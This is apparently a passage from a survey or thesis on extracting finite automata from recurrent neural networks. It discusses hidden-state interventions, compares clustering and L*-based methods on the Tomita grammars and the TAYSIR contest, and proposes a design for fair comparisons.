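| same answers on all strings | yes | yes | no |
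| same internal organization, with a separate region for each state that withstands noise | yes | no | no |

Fidelity on a stated set of strings is enough to support a claim about those strings. Kolen's objection doesn't affect this claim, because even if a method divides the hidden states badly, the automaton it extracts can still be checked against the network's answers.

A claim about all strings needs a proof. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* lists conditions under which a network behaves as a finite-state machine, and checking them is one way to prove such a claim. Each state of the machine must have its own region of hidden states, and the network must start in the region for the start state. Each symbol must take every point of a region into the region for the next state, and the output must be correct throughout each region. Both toy networks meet these conditions when the cut-off is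 0, with the positive and the negative values of h as the regions. For larger networks, recorded hidden states aren't enough to show that the conditions hold, because a region contains infinitely many points and a test covers only some of them. A failed check doesn't show that the automaton is wrong, because the failure may occur at points that no string reaches.

Evidence about the network's internal organization has to come from its hidden states. A researcher can observe whether they form groups, and can also change them to see whether the network responds as the automaton predicts. One such test swaps the hidden states of two strings that lead to the same state of the automaton. In the shallow network with the cut-off at 0.01, h is 0.644 after one b and about 0.011 after 36, and both values belong to the state Even. If the researcher replaces the first value with the second and the network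 then reads another b, the automaton predicts acceptance, but h falls below 0.01 and the network rejects.

Another intervention is to change h slightly. After 20 b's, h is about 0.995 in the steep network and 0.059 in the shallow one. If we then subtract 0.1 from each, h returns to 0.995 within a few symbols in the steep network. In the shallow network, h becomes negative, and because the cut-off is 0, every later answer is reversed. This intervention therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same answers on every input string.

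Van Rossem and Saxe report no interventions of this kind, so their evidence about internal organization consists of distances between hidden states and the timing of the mergers. Koul and colleagues' method for game-playing networks comes closer to such an intervention, because it replaces the hidden states with discrete codes while the network runs. If the network still chooses the same actions before any further training, the codes contain enough information to produce them.

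## What comparisons between methods show and why they are hard to make

Researchers rarely run several extraction methods on the same network, which makes it harder to tell which features of an automaton come from the network and which from the method. In his 2005 survey, Jacobsson found no study that compared ways of quantizing the hidden-state space, and almost none that compared extraction methods. Many comparisons since then come from papers that introduce a new method and test it against one or two older ones.

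### Search against sampling

Jacobsson's own work was an early exception. In 2003, he and Tom Ziemke compared search, which tries every symbol from every region, with sampling, which records a run on real input. They trained 100 networks with two hidden units on each of three prediction tasks, until the networks predicted every predictable symbol correctly. The first task used a stream of bits in which every third bit is the XOR of the two before it. The second used the random sequence of "ba", "dii" and "guuu", and the third used strings of n 0s followed by n 1s, for n from 1 to 10.

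They divided the hidden-state space with an even grid and counted the cells that each procedure visited. Search did the most unnecessary work on the syllables, probably because usually only one of the six letters can come next and search tries all six. They also refined the grid to see when search gave an automaton that agreed with the data, and whether that automaton then stayed the same:

| Task | Intervals per hidden unit needed | Networks whose automaton settled on finer grids |
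|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3 to 10 | 84% |
| syllables | 2 to 8 | 2% |
| n 0s, then n 1s | at least 21, and never enough for 15% of networks | 5% |

The 2 per cent for the syllables is evidence against Blair and Pollack's test, in which a growing number of states is a sign that a network's language is not regular. The syllable language is regular and the networks predicted it perfectly, but the number of states almost always kept growing. A likely reason is that the search also covers impossible sequences such as "bbb", which the networks were never trained to handle.

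Jacobsson and Ziemke recommend sampling for prediction tasks with many symbols, though they note that it tends to give stochastic machines, which are harder to analyse and minimize. Their comparison covers how much work the two procedures take and doesn't show which one gives the more faithful machine.

### One method on many networks

Two larger studies keep the extraction method fixed and vary the network. Both use k-means clustering and keep only the most frequent transitions. In one of them, from 2017, Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks on the Tomita grammars and varied the number of hidden units, the training time, the initial hidden state and the number of clusters.

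The number of clusters had a large effect on the extracted automata. With fewer than eight clusters, the automata for most grammars were inaccurate and varied a lot. Larger networks were less sensitive to the number of clusters. On grammar 3, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct automaton for most numbers of clusters, while smaller networks did so for a narrower range.

The success rates, from 50 per cent on grammar 3 to 100 per cent on grammar 1, depend on the range of 3 to 15 clusters that the study used. Grammar 3 needs five states, so the 20 extractions with three or four clusters had to fail. Without them, the success rate on grammar 3 would be 59 per cent.

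Wang and colleagues found that the initial hidden state made little difference once there were enough clusters. They present this as an answer to Kolen, who had shown that nearby hidden states can lead to very different outputs. But Kolen varied the initial state of a single, fixed network, whereas Wang and colleagues trained ten networks per grammar, each with its own random initial state, so training could adapt the weights to that state.

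To study training time, they trained on strings of 3 to 15 symbols and then tested the networks and automata on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols:

| Grammar | Epochs | Network's accuracy, short strings | Network's accuracy, length 200 | Automaton's accuracy, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
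| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On grammars 3 and 4, the automaton can be far more accurate than its network, but this makes it less faithful to the network. After 40 epochs on grammar 4, the automaton was right on every long string and the network was right on 1 per cent of them, so the two agreed on only 1 per cent. The network accepts almost every long string, which the automaton does not show.

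The test on grammar 4 is also very easy to pass. The researchers kept the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings, and almost every string of length 200 contains 000, which the grammar forbids. A sample of 100,000 almost certainly contains no accepted strings, so an automaton that rejected everything would also have scored 100 per cent.

The same problem affects their comparison of small networks with incorrect automata. Two networks with nine hidden units, trained on grammars 3 and 4, were 100 per cent accurate on short strings, while the automata extracted from them were 93 and 98 per cent accurate. On longer strings, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the share of rejected strings rises with length, and the incorrect automata reject most of the same strings as the correct ones.

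Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the same procedure to five types of network: Elman, second-order, LSTM, GRU and multiplicative integration networks, which multiply the input and hidden-state terms. They asked whether extraction gets harder as the grammar gets more complex, and proposed two measures of complexity.

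The first is a kind of entropy. Suppose a grammar accepts a share r of the 2ᴺ strings of length N, and someone lists all these strings in random order. The expected number of neighbours in the list with different labels is 2r(1 − r) · 2ᴺ, and

entropy at length N = (1/N) · log₂[2r(1 − r) · 2ᴺ]

Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, so the expected number is about 2 and the entropy at length 14 is 1/14, or about 0.07. Grammar 5 accepts half of the strings of length 14, so its entropy is 13/14, or about 0.93.

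The second measure is the average edit distance. It counts how many symbols have to change to give a string the opposite label, averages this count separately over the accepted and the rejected strings, and takes the mean of the two averages. For grammar 5, changing any symbol is enough, so the distance is 1. For grammar 1 at length 14, the accepted string needs one change and a rejected string needs seven on average, because every 0 has to become a 1, so the distance is 4.

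| Grammars | Entropy at length 14 | Limit for long strings | Average edit distance at length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3, 4 | 0.88, 0.92 | between 0 and 1 | 1.30, 1.22 |
| 5, 6 | 0.93, 0.92 | 1 | 1.00 |

Extraction failed most often on grammars 5 and 6. Only second-order and multiplicative integration networks gave a correct automaton for them, though according to one passage of the paper, only second-order networks succeeded on grammar 5. Every type of network gave some correct automata for the other grammars, but the success rate was rarely above 50 per cent except on grammar 1. For grammar 2, Elman networks gave automata with nearly perfect accuracy, but only about one in ten was exactly correct.

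Complexity in this sense may not have caused the failures. The language of all strings that begin with 1 also has a limiting entropy of 1 and an average edit distance of 1, although a three-state automaton recognizes it and a network has to remember only the first symbol. The networks also differed in size, with about 30,100 parameters for grammar 5, about 10,500 for grammar 6, and 1,220 for all the other grammars.

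Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in LSTMs and GRUs may recognize states that are not separated by distance. If so, k-means could not find them, and the extraction method is at fault. The query method of Weiss and colleagues, which doesn't need states to form clusters, found the correct automaton for GRUs on all seven grammars, though these were not the GRUs that Wang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues leave the use of their set-up to compare extraction methods to future work.

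### One learner with three searches for counterexamples

Experiments from Graz come closer to a comparison of methods. Muškardin kept L\* as the learner and varied only the search for counterexamples. One version uses the original program by Weiss and colleagues to compare the hypothesis with the network's hidden states. Another draws random strings and stops when it reaches a PAC guarantee. The third, the randomized W-method, builds its test strings from the current hypothesis.

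The networks had two layers of 50 hidden units and made no errors on their training and validation strings. Each extraction could take up to 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the final automata:

| Tomita grammar | Minimal DFA | Hidden states | Random strings | Randomized W-method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
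| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L\* adds states only when the network's outputs require them, so if it produces a larger automaton, that proves that a smaller one extracted from the same network does not match the network exactly. On six of the seven grammars, the networks therefore made errors that did not show up on their training and validation strings. On grammar 7, the search through hidden states stopped at two states, too few even for the language the network was trained on.

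The randomized W-method was especially efficient after it found a first error. In a separate run on grammar 3, it needed 1,428 test strings to refute the correct five-state automaton, and then between 4 and 124 for each further counterexample. Random sampling needed 33,929 strings to refute the same automaton and more than 20,000 for each of the next two counterexamples. Muškardin explains that every error adds states to the hypothesis, from which the method can start new tests.

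He also tried to refute automata that the other two versions had accepted for balanced parentheses. The version using hidden states had stopped after two counterexamples, )) and (()), and the randomized W-method found further counterexamples within five seconds each. To refute the automaton from random sampling, it needed 166 strings on average. A variant that more often picks symbols leading to a different state needed at most 14, because it rarely picks letters, which don't affect the nesting. This variant relies on knowing something about the language in advance.

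These results are good evidence that the randomized W-method finds more errors in such networks. They don't show that its automata match the networks better on most strings. The thesis measures accuracy by the number of states, but Weiss and colleagues' 134-state automaton for email addresses did hardly better than chance. The other two searches also weren't used to try to refute the larger automata, so we don't know how easily they could have done so.

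### A contest on shared networks

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, describe a contest in which every team had to extract a simpler model from the same trained networks. Over 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. In the track for networks that accept or reject strings, the organizers calculated

score = ½ · error + ¼ · (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ · (model's running time / network's running time)

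The error is the share of hidden test strings on which the model and the network disagree, so it measures fidelity. Lower scores are better. Some of the networks had learned their tasks badly, which is unusual and useful:

| Task | Network's own accuracy | Lowest error of a submitted model | Error of the organizers' k-means baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 44.8% |
| 1.2 | 99.8% | 0% | 50.0% |
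| 1.8 | 73.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 1.9 | 63.9% | 0.7% | 92.7% |
| 1.11 | 59.8% | 0.8% | 71.0% |

Muškardin's team had the lowest error on all five and won the contest overall, using L\* and a related algorithm with strong counterexample searches. For task 1.9, it stopped learning after 200 rounds, which gives an automaton of about 200 states. This automaton agreed with a poor network on more than 99 per cent of the test strings. For task 1.1, going from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error only from 12 to 7.5 per cent. (The thesis prints these figures as 0.12 and 0.075 per cent, but the organizers' table gives the second as a fraction.)

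Task 1.8 shows why every comparison should include a trivial model. The baseline and two of the three leading teams had exactly the same error, which suggests that each gave a single answer for all strings. The winning team's error was only 0.02 percentage points lower.

On tasks 1.2 to 1.7, the leading models made almost no errors, so memory use determined their ranking. But most of the measured memory was used by the software that ran the models. In the organizers' set-up, even an empty model used 120 megabytes, and the amount varied with software versions. An automaton with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes up only 37 kilobytes. The ranking therefore provides very little information about the extracted automata, and the score doesn't measure how readable they are.

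The contest is also a poor test of clustering. The organizers left out networks on which their baseline was already nearly perfect, so it did badly on those that remained. Clustering methods, unlike black-box methods, need a single hidden state that depends only on the symbols read so far. Five of the eleven networks in this track have no such state because they read each string in both directions.

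### Why the results do not add up to a ranking

The studies differ on what counts as a good result. Suppose a network trained on Tomita 3 makes a few rare errors, and a method returns the correct five-state automaton. Wang and colleagues would count this as a success because the automaton matches the grammar, while Muškardin would count it as a failure because the automaton does not reproduce the network's errors.

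This difference also affects the most direct comparison of clustering with L\*, *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), which applied both methods to the same networks. On networks fully trained on the Tomita grammars, the two methods did about equally well. On partly trained ones, L\* could return more than 100 states for grammars 5 and 6, while clustering stayed close to the correct number. The paper treats this as instability in L\*. But describing a partly trained network's behavior may take that many states, in which case L\* would be the more faithful method.

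Even when two studies use the same method, grammar and type of network, the results can be opposite:

| Study | Network | Extraction | Grammars 5 and 6 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Elman | k-means, 3 to 15 clusters | never correct | sometimes correct |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Elman | k-means, 20 clusters | 100% accuracy | 57% accuracy on average |

Merrill and Tsilivis used more clusters than Wang and colleagues. They also trained their networks on strings of 100 symbols, while Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 12 symbols for grammars 5 and 6 and at most 16 for grammar 7. Either difference might explain the reversal, as might the way each study built its samples, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Reasonable experimental choices can therefore make k-means perform very well or very badly as a baseline.

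The Tomita grammars are now too easy a benchmark for ranking good methods. State merging and L\* with random sampling have both had perfect or nearly perfect scores on them, and Slimi and colleagues' method has done the same on numerical versions of the grammars.

Knowing the target automaton also influences how researchers choose a method's settings. A researcher who knows that the answer has at most five states can see that 3 to 15 clusters is a sensible range. For a network trained on medical records, nobody knows the right number of clusters or can calculate a success rate. A method that needs careful settings therefore looks better in these experiments than it would in practice.

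Time limits also differ. Weiss and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per extraction in one experiment and 400 in another, Muškardin allowed 500, and Okudono and colleagues allowed up to 10,000, and they all used different computers. If the automaton L\* is building is still growing when time runs out, its final size depends partly on the speed of the computer.

The reported settings don't always fit the results. For random sampling, Muškardin gives ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 in the parentheses experiment, which allows about 6,700 strings for the third equivalence query. The run on grammar 3 used 33,929, so it apparently used different settings. That run ended with 46 states, while the run in the main table ended with five. The two runs of the randomized W-method reached 431 and 3,945 states. The thesis repeats its experiments but prints only one representative run of each, so a reader can't see how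 much the results usually vary.

Failed runs are even harder to find, because many papers give only averages over completed extractions. Jacobsson and Ziemke do report that, on one task, search never reached agreement with the data for 15 per cent of their networks. More than 30 teams registered for the contest but submitted nothing, and nobody knows which methods they tried.

Some older methods, such as Watrous and Kuhn's, are described too vaguely to repeat exactly. Having the code helps, though code can contain errors, as the first version of Slimi and colleagues' code did.

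### A design for a fair comparison

A fair comparison could start with the networks from the TAYSIR contest. The contest's website, *Transformers+RNN*, links to a public archive of the networks and their data. The comparison would have to restore the networks that the baseline solved and add some on which other methods do well. It would also need networks with known faults, which could be obtained by training on a few wrong labels, as Wang and colleagues did in their work on verification, or by saving each network both early and late in training.

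A comparison should include at least ten separate training runs for each language and type of network. In both studies by Wang and colleagues, the 130 extractions per grammar came from only ten networks, so they amount to ten independent cases with 13 variations each. Even with ten networks, one of two equally good methods would win on at least seven about a third of the time. With 30 networks, one would win on at least 21 only about 4 per cent of the time.

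Researchers should choose the settings for every method on one group of networks and then keep them fixed for the rest. Otherwise a method with many settings gets more chances to succeed.

The budget should count the symbols that the network processes, whether to answer queries or to record hidden states, because this number doesn't depend on the computer. State merging on 300 strings of ten symbols uses 3,000, while the third equivalence query with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 uses about 80,000 if the strings have 12 symbols on average. Every method would return its best automaton after 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million symbols. The comparison should report running time separately, since it also matters to users and the symbol count doesn't include the time spent on clustering and minimization.

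Fidelity needs several sets of test strings:

- strings like those in the training data;
- equal numbers of strings that the network accepts and rejects;
- strings ten times as long as the training strings;
- strings that differ by one symbol from a string the network accepts.

The results should stay separate, because an average over the four sets would hide the differences they are meant to show.

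Automata can also be compared without choosing a distribution of test strings. If two automata with n and m states are not equivalent, they disagree on some string of fewer than n + m symbols, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest one. Running the network on that string shows which automaton differs from the network. Doing this for every pair of methods would extend Muškardin's attempts at refutation to both directions, so that each method's automaton is checked against the other's. This can't detect an error that all the automata share, so test strings are still needed.

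Size comparisons should use complete, minimized automata, so that all methods count garbage states in the same way. A graph would then plot each method's fidelity as a curve at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states. L\* produces automata of different sizes through its successive hypotheses, and k-means does so through different numbers of clusters. A method that returns only one automaton would have a single point, comparable with the other curves at that size. The graph should also include an automaton that gives the same answer to every string.

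A run that exceeds its budget should be scored on the last automaton it produced, or on the one-answer automaton if it produced none. For the languages with a known target, a separate table should report accuracy, to show which methods recover the intended rule from a faulty network rather than reproduce the fault.
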